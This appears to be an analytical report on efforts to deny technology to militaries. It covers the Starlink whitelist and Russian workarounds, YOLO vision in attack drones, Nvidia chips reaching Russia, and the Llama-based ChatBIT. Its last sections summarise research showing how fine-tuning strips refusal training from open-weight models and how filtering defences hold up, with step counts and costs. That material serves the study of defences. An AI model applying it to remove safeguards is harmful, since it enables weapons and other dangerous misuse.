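A person familiar with the work told Shuster that SpaceX wrote the whitelist software in about a day. Russian military bloggers reported lost connections on 4 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, dates the general cut-off to 5 February, three days after the announcement.

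Registration also caused minor problems for Ukraine. Officials updated the list of registered terminals only once a day at first, and some Ukrainian terminals lost service before their owners had registered them. Some soldiers feared that registration was a first step towards confiscating terminals they had bought themselves. Still, Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence ministry's adviser on the matter, said the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

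### What changed at the front

Pro-war Russian commentators, who had no reason to flatter Ukraine, described chaos. One, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Two senior Russian defence officials denied serious harm, and one claimed that troops had used Starlink mainly to mislead the enemy. Russian bloggers dismissed this as public relations.

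The cut-off's effect on the fighting is harder to judge. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The Insider gives the average for January and February as about 180 a day, so 1 February was exceptional and most of the drop was a return to normal. The drop also came two or three days before the mass disconnection.

The claims about territory vary even more:

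| Who made the estimate | Ground Ukraine retook | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The Insider, using data from the Institute for the Study of War | More than 200 square kilometres | Less than a week in February |
| A more conservative estimate that The Insider also reports | 49 square kilometres | The same advance |
| President Volodymyr Zelensky | More than 300 square kilometres | First three weeks of February |
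| General Oleksandr Syrsky, Ukraine's commander | More than 400 square kilometres | About a month |

NATO officials and independent analysts credited the Starlink cut-off for the advance. But Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, which could explain much of the advance. OSW reports that some Ukrainian sources disputed part of it, saying that Russia had never captured the towns in question and that they lay in a grey zone. OSW also describes Russian advances near Sloviansk and Kostiantynivka in the same week, so the disruption did not stop Russian attacks everywhere.

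The evidence is better for drones. Rubikon posted no videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines between the start of February and the publication of The Insider's account. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniya drones had disappeared from supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The speed limit probably contributed to this, since it came into force a few days before the whitelist. Fedorov named the cut-off as his top achievement when he summed up his time as minister in July, according to NV.

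### Paid registrations and a Ukrainian trap

Russia got round the whitelist within weeks, if not days, mainly by paying Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. In February the SSU detained a couple in the Odesa region who had allegedly agreed to do this for $30 per terminal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026). A Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian officials also warned that Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals.

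A group of Ukrainian hackers called the 256th Cyber Assault Division exploited the rush by setting up fake registration services on Telegram for Russian soldiers. The group said that in a week it collected the positions of 2,420 Russian terminals, almost $6,000 in fees, and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for money. The Insider reports that Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation, though Shuster noted that nobody could independently verify the numbers. Russian soldiers buying a registration now had to consider that the seller might pass their position to Ukrainian artillery.

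By spring the trade had become more organised. The news outlet Verstka found sellers offering "white Starlinks", terminals registered to Ukrainians and then taken to Russian forces through third countries or occupied territory. UNN's *Russian troops are increasingly bypassing Starlink blocking through accounts of Ukrainian citizens* reports prices reaching more than 100,000 roubles, or over $1,000. A soldier with enough money no longer needed special skill, so bypassing the block became routine after about two or three months. But the price made it difficult to supply a whole army this way.

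The SSU announced a series of cases. Ракурс's *Российский агент зарегистрировал для оккупантов 27 «Старлинков»* describes one in the front-line town of Izium, and 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026) describes a scheme that the service interrupted in October. Most of the suspects below had not stood trial when the service announced their cases.

| Case in 2026 | Terminals | Alleged method |
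|---|---|---|
| Late June, eight suspects | Not given | Registered terminals in their own names and recruited others |
| 24 July, Kyiv | 76 | Forged passports and an unwitting postal worker |
| 25 July, Dnipro | More than 1,000 | Straw buyers' personal data, used at post offices |
| 10 August, Dnipro and Zhytomyr | Not given | Acquaintances and paid front persons |
| August, Izium | 27 | An agent's registrations; one terminal reached Russian troops in occupied territory |
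| October | 148 planned | An 18-year-old whom the SSU detained |

In the Dnipro case, the SSU says a man recruited by Russian intelligence through Telegram first registered a terminal in his own name, then registered others in other people's names. After finding him, the SSU blocked all the terminals in the scheme. It has not said how long they had worked before that, so the repair time is unknown. A thousand terminals is about half a percent of those in Ukraine, which may help explain how the scheme grew so large.

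These are only the schemes the SSU discovered. Khimich argues that a service open to civilians on a mass scale cannot reliably exclude military users, so a government must either restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. The cases support this argument, but they do not show that Russian forces have regained the access they had in January, when almost every trench was on the same network, according to a Ukrainian military expert who spoke to The Insider. In August Euromaidan Press still described Russian use as significantly constrained.

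SpaceX also kept a speed limit for ordinary accounts. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that these accounts lose their connection at an average of just over 70 kilometres per hour, while special military accounts are exempt. A terminal that a Russian agent registers to a civilian can therefore serve a command post but is much less useful on a fast drone.

### Russian substitutes

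Most Russian units had to switch to worse communication systems. Beskrestnov said that by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. Drone units used mesh networks more, in which radios pass a signal from one to the next. Other soldiers laid fibre-optic cable, set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas or went back to field telephones.

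Yamal's satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Soldiers complained that the dish was huge, that wind and snow knocked it out of alignment, and that 50 gigabytes of data cost 6,000 roubles. Ukrainian drone crews could also locate a command post by its large dish. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command.

Russia's long-term alternative to Starlink is Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. In February, Meduza reported that production of the satellites had not begun, although Russia had expected to have the network running by 2027. Work was continuing in October, when Ukraine named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms involved in the project. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) notes that 23 of them faced no sanctions from Ukraine's allies.

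### Why the whitelist worked, and why it came so late

Under the terms of use, SpaceX could disconnect Russian soldiers, but it had no way to recognise them. It could not identify them by location, because the two armies' positions were often intermingled, or by speed, because both armies flew drones. The whitelist solved the problem because Ukraine could find out which terminals its own people used and SpaceX could refuse all the others.

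The whitelist is also difficult and risky to bypass repeatedly. Each false registration readmits only one terminal, whereas one altered firmware can unlock a whole model of drone. Registering a terminal falsely usually requires somebody inside Ukraine, where the police can make arrests, and it leaves a name and a registration record. The suspects in the August cases face eight to twelve years in prison, and those in the Kyiv case face life. A false registration also works only until Ukraine discovers it and has the terminal blocked.

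The technology for all of this already existed in 2024. That February, Fedorov warned that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. Ukraine had far more unverified terminals than Russia, so its own forces would have lost the most from a sudden block. A careful registration campaign could have reduced that risk, as it did two years later, but it would have disrupted thousands of units to remove what was then mainly a Russian communications tool. Russian drone strikes on roads, trains and aircraft far behind the front later made that disruption worth accepting.

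SpaceX also had to agree. Meduza writes that the company had appeared willing to ignore Russian use. The person who described the software work to Shuster called the change a "political decision" by Musk, whose motive was unclear even to people inside SpaceX. After he decided, the software took a day and the disconnection less than a week. Nearly all of the two-year delay was therefore due to incentives and willingness rather than engineering.

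### The October 2026 restrictions on Ukraine

The special accounts that exempted Ukrainian drones from the speed limit also separated them from other users' terminals. The accounts used Starshield, SpaceX's more secure military service, which the US Defense Department manages. On the night of 14 October 2026, without warning, these accounts began to lose their connection at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour.

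Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) and Militarnyi both cite reports that the White House was behind the restriction, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Zelensky. Washington did not officially confirm this. Kirill Lyukov, who heads drone technology at a Ukrainian military charity, suspected pressure over Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries but did not rule out a software fault. In Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026), a defence ministry source says the service was working again on 15 October, but Militarnyi reported the next day that it was still not back to normal.

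On 24 October Musk cited the terms of use as justification, writing that Ukraine had used a civilian service for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole" the week before. Ukrainian officials disputed the accusation, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). The accusation also fits poorly with SpaceX's conduct in February, when it restored the connections of Ukrainian drone units within days and its staff had instructions to "use Starlink for anything to help Ukraine". Zelensky said the terminals were again working at the speeds Ukraine needed, although Beskrestnov said a cap of 100 miles per hour remained.

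In May Musk complained that US military contractors had broken the same rule by connecting attack drones to the civilian network instead of Starshield, according to IBTimes UK's *It's a Direct Violation of Terms of Service*. Reuters had reported that SpaceX raised its price for connecting each drone from $5,000 to nearly $25,000, a story Musk called false. For the US military, the ban on weapons mainly determined which SpaceX service it had to buy.

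Shuster reports that Ukraine had experimented with mesh networks for its drones since SpaceX's first restrictions, but nothing came close to Starlink. After the October restrictions, a drone battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that "sooner or later this day would come" and that it also had systems that could work without Starlink.

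## Open-source computer vision in attack drones

The developer of a free vision program cannot shut it off in a drone, because anyone can copy the program, load it onto a small computer inside the drone and run it without any outside connection. SpaceX, by contrast, could cut off a drone in flight because the pilot steered it through the company's satellites.

Computer vision is the branch of AI that finds and identifies objects in images. One of its most popular tools is YOLO, short for "you only look once", which Joseph Redmon and three colleagues introduced in 2015. It marks the cars, people or animals in a picture fast enough to keep up with video, so it suits jobs such as counting traffic. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that reportedly uses a later version of YOLO to pick out vehicles, infrastructure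 and people.

Skydio, an American drone maker, developed its tracking software so that consumer drones could follow athletes, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The company later adapted it to detect military targets and has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

### Why jamming created the demand

Many of the war's attack drones are "first-person-view" (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. They began as racing drones. A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio commands with noise. Russian units place jammers around valuable equipment, so a pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. Ukraine's own jammers cause some of the same failures. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

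Guidance software removes the need for a radio link during the final approach. The pilot flies the drone within sight of a target, selects the target on the screen and hands control to the software, which tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. The software also makes up for inexperience. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day.

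Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on free software and existing vision models. Most attack drones fly only once, so expensive custom work would rarely be worth the cost. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs about $50 to $100.

### From first trials to volume production

Ukrainian volunteers began in 2022 with software that helped analysts study footage but did not steer anything. They trained it on video from roadside cameras to recognise Russian vehicles, then switched to drone video after Russian forces withdrew from the north.

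*Embracing Drone Diversity* (Kunertova, 2025), a paper for King's College London, dates the Ukrainian government's push for onboard AI in drones to September 2023. During 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, so the order covered only about one in 200.

Russia's Lancet attack drone seems to draw on its maker's civilian software. The maker, ZALA Aero, also sells drones for detecting forest fires, floods and faults in energy installations. A Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach, and CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the company's civilian image-analysis software. CSIS infers that the two share the same design. It is less clear how much the software does, because Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one Lancet attack on a fast-moving boat thought a person had probably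 steered the drone to the end.

Russian volunteers first built the Molniya, a drone of foam and plywood, in their garages. The first ones reportedly cost about $300 each, while estimates for a Lancet are around $50,000. The first reports of the Molniya's use date from May 2024, and the state later paid for mass production. Every mass-produced version now comes with simple vision guidance. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, and about 400 Lancets.

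The Molniya's software only keeps the drone pointed at an object the operator has selected, and cannot identify that object. The V2U can search for a target by itself. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a place where vehicles and civilians had gathered, and attacked. V2Us that Ukraine recovered that October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have called them off.

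On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) cites the New York Times' finding that an experimental AI system on an Nvidia minicomputer guided the drone. According to The Insider, operators sent it to the station and the software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the exact target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. The Insider calls these the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a system, although CSIS also links the V2U drone to civilian casualties.

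### How often guided drones hit

The best-known reason to add guidance is a large improvement in the hit rate, but the figures are rough:

| Conditions | Strikes that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones without guidance | 10–20% | CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots without guidance | 30–50% | CSIS |
| FPV drones under intense jamming | 30–50% | Kunertova |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80% | CSIS |

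CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance systems. It cites no trial in which soldiers flew guided and unguided drones at similar targets under similar jamming. It also counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so a successful strike might leave a tank damaged but still usable.

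How much guidance improves a strike's chance of success depends heavily on the comparison. CSIS describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges allow a gain of 3.5 to eight times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times. If commanders gave the first guided drones to their best crews, the crews' skill explains some of the gain. CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but the same success rates roughly imply this, so it adds little independent evidence.

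Another reason for doubt is that Kunertova's rate for drones under intense jamming is higher than CSIS's rate for ordinary unguided drones. The two figures may describe different crews or different stretches of the front. Guidance plausibly helps, since it removes a known cause of failure, but nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much.

Kunertova concluded in April 2025 that drone operations showed "limited military use of AI on the battlefield". This is compatible with a high hit rate for drones with the software, because few drones had it. She also gave reasons why the software might spread slowly: tiny changes to an image can make a vision model misclassify it, war provides little stable training data, and the models match patterns without understanding the situation around them. The failed approach in Zaporizhzhia more than a year later suggests that such weaknesses persisted.

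By mid-2026 the Hudson Institute's Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, was describing a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". He cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80% of casualties in 2025, but that figure includes drones steered by hand. The Molniya launches are better evidence that AI guidance had spread. At the September 2025 rate of 2,200 a month, Russia would have used more than 10,000 of them in five months, as many as Ukraine began buying in 2024. That monthly rate is still small compared with the roughly 165,000 drones a month that Ukraine was building in 2024.

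### Software licences and the authors' objections

Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other programmers released a fourth version of YOLO that April. In June the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5, the version that reportedly ended up in the V2U. Redmon could not withdraw what he had already published or stop others from building on it.

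The licences did not forbid military use either. Under the accepted definition of open source, a licence may not exclude any field of activity. YOLOv5's licence requires people who distribute a modified version to share their source code, but it does not restrict what they use the software for. A Russian arms maker that kept its modified code secret might break the sharing rule, but to enforce it, YOLOv5's developer would have to sue in a Russian court over software inside a weapon.

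A developer could write a licence that bans use in weapons, but could then no longer call the software open source. The ban would probably deter companies that fear lawsuits, though it would do little to stop a Russian volunteer working in a garage.

Export controls on software have similar gaps. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they usually apply only if a control list names the software, or if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item such as a weapon. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. So a general vision model can cross borders freely. A version trained to recognise tanks might need a permit, but if Russian engineers train it in Russia, it never crosses a border.

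"Catch-all" rules can cover unlisted software for military use, but under the common international standards they apply to countries under a UN arms embargo, and Russia is not under one. SIPRI suggests extending them to other high-risk destinations. Enforcement would still be difficult because downloads don't go through customs.

Some Ukrainian makers of drone guidance systems have added locks to them. One widely used system needs a PIN before each mission, so that a Russian soldier who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. Makers also encrypt their software. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, and that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. These protections cover what Ukrainian companies added, but Russian engineers can still download the same free tools and build on them.

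### American chips in Russian weapons

Chips should be easier to control than software because somebody has to carry them across a border. Nvidia, the American company best known for its AI training chips, also makes the Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. One $249 version is meant for developers and students, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. The United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022. Jackson (2026) writes in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022.

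Ukrainian investigators have since recovered Jetsons from several Russian weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes one in the Lancet-3, and investigators also found them in the V2U and in a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed shot down in June 2025. Jackson searched Ukraine's public database in November 2026 and counted nine Nvidia entries across seven kinds of drone and missile. The entries show how widely Russian designers use the parts, but not how many they use.

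The problem extends beyond Nvidia. CSIS counted 705 components in Russian unmanned systems that are useful for AI. American companies accounted for about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while China supplied less than 9% of all the parts. Most of the Western components in the Geran-5, which Ukraine shot down in the first days of 2026, were also American, according to The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone*.

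The Jetson in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile cannot be old stock, though some of the other finds could be. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that this Jetson model came out in 2023, the year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices. Investigators dated the module to March 2025, and Ukraine announced the find in August 2026, so it went from the factory to a Russian missile in 17 months or less. Ukraine's defence intelligence service said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

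TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation of customs records by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. More than 300 companies sold Nvidia products to Russian buyers after February 2022, and most of the goods were already under US or EU sanctions when they shipped. Nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on sanctions lists. But most sellers appear only once in the records, so blacklisting a company after a shipment may not prevent the next one.

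Yle's $108 million total is a minimum, and it covers all Nvidia hardware, not only parts for weapons. TechSpot also reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 servers in five months, which India's trade rules allowed. Of these, 998 contained Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total, so the records must have missed some shipments or listed them under other names.

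### What the controls changed

There is little sign that the controls reduced the flow of Nvidia hardware to Russia. US investigators estimated that about $17 million of it arrived through unofficial channels in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Russia field testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia*. Yle's minimum works out to roughly $23 million a year, but the methods differ, so the higher figure does not prove that the trade grew.

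Russian customs recorded a 95% fall in imports of Intel processors in 2024, but the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. The recorded drop may partly reflect how importers described the goods.

The effect on prices is harder to judge, because customs totals do not show what a drone factory pays for one module. The price would matter most for the cheapest drones. If smuggling tripled the cost of a $249 computer to about $750, a $50,000 Lancet would become about 1% more expensive, but the computer would cost more than twice as much as an early $300 Molniya. Makers of expensive weapons can therefore afford a large markup from smugglers, while makers of cheap ones have a reason to use simpler parts.

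Sanctions have most clearly affected drone design. CSIS reports that the Molniya's designers wanted a drone that would withstand sanctions, and used ordinary civilian electronics partly because governments find them hard to restrict. This is a form of displacement. The Molniya's simple guidance also needs less computing power than software that identifies targets. Sanctions explain only part of the choice, because the need to keep costs down would also have favored a simple design with civilian parts.

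Controls may have hurt larger Russian projects more. Kronshtadt, which makes big reconnaissance and strike drones, depended on foreign components and government contracts. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS lists sanctions among the causes, alongside debt, bureaucracy and the loss of an investor. Unlike a small workshop, a maker of complex aircraft with long development times cannot redesign them around whatever parts arrive.

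China's export controls also had a mixed effect. Since 2023 Chinese law has barred exports of drones and certain parts to Russia or Ukraine for military use. Investigators for Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) posed as Russian buyers, said the parts were for military production, and still found a network of companies willing to sell. The ban helped push Ukraine towards domestic production, and Ukrainian companies made about 96% of the drones its forces used in 2024. Yet Kasapoğlu found in 2026 that these manufacturers still relied heavily on Chinese components.

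Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor it found breaking US export controls (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). After a Jetson was found in the missile, Nvidia said that it "cannot track products after they are sold" and that resellers offer used Jetsons. Jetsons work offline, so Nvidia cannot disconnect them the way SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal. But investigators were able to date the missile's module to a particular month. If its markings also identify the individual unit, Nvidia could work out which distributor first received it, much as arms tracers did with Islamic State's drones. Nvidia did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

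## Language models that anyone can download

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, so anyone can run and alter them, as engineers do with YOLO. YOLO's licence allows any use, but Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Researchers linked to China's army still built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama.

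### ChatBIT and the Llama licence

ChatBIT answers questions on military subjects and helps process intelligence. Six researchers from three institutions built it by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report carried in Dawn. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

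Accounts differ on the date of the ChatBIT paper and the model used to build the tool. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) dates the paper to March 2024 and traces the tool to the first Llama-13B, which Meta's researchers presented in February 2023. Reuters dates the paper to June 2024 and names Llama 2 as the base model. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023).

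| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | Meta's researchers present the first Llama models |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| March or June 2024 | ChatBIT's authors publish their paper |
| August 2024 | Researchers at NORINCO, a state arms maker, present work on Llama 2 in combat simulations |
| October 2024 | Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, publish work on Llama 2 and radar jamming |
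| 1 November 2024 | Reuters and Cheung report on ChatBIT |

The time from release to paper was therefore about 13 months by Cheung's account and 11 by Reuters'. Both are upper limits on the time to first bypass, because the work came before the paper. The researchers also had no technical barrier to get past, so the delay probably reflects the time they took to choose a model, collect data and publish.

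It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. Its developers reported that it outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, but they used measures that compare a model's wording with a reference text. Such measures are weak evidence that an officer could rely on the answers. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the developers did not specify whether it was in service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. Training a model from scratch takes that much data, but ChatBIT inherited its general abilities from Llama, so the small dataset also shows how little its developers had to add.

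Meta could check users only when they downloaded the model. Meta asks for contact details on its download page, but a user can give false ones or get a copy from somebody else. Once a user has a copy, Meta does not see their requests, so it cannot detect a forbidden use. Reuters and Cheung found this one by reading papers the researchers had chosen to publish. A military unit that kept its work secret could have used Llama without Meta knowing.

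Meta could then rely only on the restrictions in its licence agreement. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta could terminate the researchers' licence, and disputes under the agreement go to Californian courts. But terminating a licence does not delete any files, and a Californian court has little hold over a Chinese military institute.

Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It also said the role of a single "outdated" American model was irrelevant because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The researchers still chose Llama, so it must have had some value to them. Meta's argument is stronger now that China has powerful open-weight models of its own. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Meta's objection to military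 use was also selective, since it let US military contractors use Llama days after the ChatBIT report (Fortune, 2024).

Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that withholding weights would protect national security. Adversaries can also use a hosted model, extract its training data, or copy its abilities from its answers alone. They are right that withholding weights is not a complete solution, but the maker of a hosted model can at least suspend accounts.

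### Why refusal training comes off

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research that describes such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

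A user who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, because the same kind of training that taught it to decline can teach it to comply. Researchers measure resistance to this in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly based on a small batch of examples. According to O'Brien and colleagues, users could consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps or fewer.

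Some protections fail even when nobody is trying to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly became ineffective when they fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

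Refusals may hardly have mattered for ChatBIT. In one example from the ChatBIT paper, the model described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which most chatbots would do without refusing.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

If fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that a model already has, keeping the model from learning it might be a more lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, tested this idea with biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons.

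Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 to 9% of documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put back those it classified as harmless. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

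The team used questions about related but publishable biology instead of truly dangerous knowledge, and removed many that a model could answer by guesswork. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, compared with the 25% expected from chance. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team saw no decline on unrelated subjects.

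The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as with the best earlier methods.

Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the dangerous information they needed. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. That is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand or apply the passage.

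They also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Most military uses would be similarly hard to filter out because they draw on general abilities. A model that can write flight software for a delivery drone has learned programming, mathematics and physics, and a developer could not remove these without ruining the model for everyone else. ChatBIT summarises and answers questions, which are even more general abilities.

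### When the attacker sets the budget

Most proposed protections are added to a finished model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods meant to withstand hostile fine-tuning. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others try to ensure that harmful training also damages the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

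The team applied six of these defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then attacked each protected model at three training intensities, for a total of 72 attacks of 3,375 steps each. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for a harmful request. The score ended higher than it started in every run, by 0.37 on average. At the highest intensity, the six protected copies of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while an unprotected copy reached 0.528.

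The count of 72 makes the defences look more uniformly weak than they were, because it includes increases as small as 0.022. One method, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. However, even before the attack, the protected Zephyr answered only about 43% of ordinary test questions correctly, compared with 66% for the unprotected version. On another model protected by VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and ended at 0.24, but the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 46% to 26%. The defence partly succeeded in that case, because an attacker would have little use for the resulting model.

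Earlier evaluations typically stopped the attack after a fixed amount of training. This favours the defender, who has to prepare the model before release for attacks that haven't happened yet. One method might protect against small changes to the weights, and another against a short simulated attack. The defender can't renew this protection after release, when a real attacker can train the model for as long as they choose. Once the weights have changed more than the defender prepared for, harmful training can work much as it would on an unprotected model.

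A result such as "withstands 500 steps" is therefore useful only if attackers would stop there, and they have little reason to. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout an attack and comparing the results with those of an unprotected model under the same attack. Their own test was also limited in length, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr after longer training.

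The same problem affects the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of that length would cost about $50 in rented computing time. At half a cent per step, raising a model's resistance from 500 steps to 10,000 increases the attacker's computing bill from $2.50 to $50.

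That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the bigger obstacle. The datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and they think a collection of dangerous text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This might stop a lone amateur but not a defence ministry, and an army may already have much of the data it needs. The ChatBIT researchers, for example, had military dialogue records.

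Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on AI models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may offer more protection in larger models.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the *Deep Ignorance* filter caused the resistance. A model can have many mathematically equivalent versions that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. A conversion that took little compute made the filtered model learn its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, and another made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. But these attacks lasted fewer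 than 300 steps, and on new questions the converted filtered model scored 54%, against 60% for the original unfiltered model. The filter may therefore have had some effect.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that goes further than filtering, in which the developer actively suppresses unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In a test on medical knowledge, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. The test model had only 1 billion parameters. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, undoing the suppression would still cost only about $1,000 in computing.

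### What a displaced user gives up

A user blocked by the maker of a hosted model can switch to an open-weight model much stronger than the ones in these experiments. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download. Few people own hardware that can run it, but Willison notes that seven providers already offered online access, most at Moonshot's own price. If one provider closes a user's account, the user can move to another.

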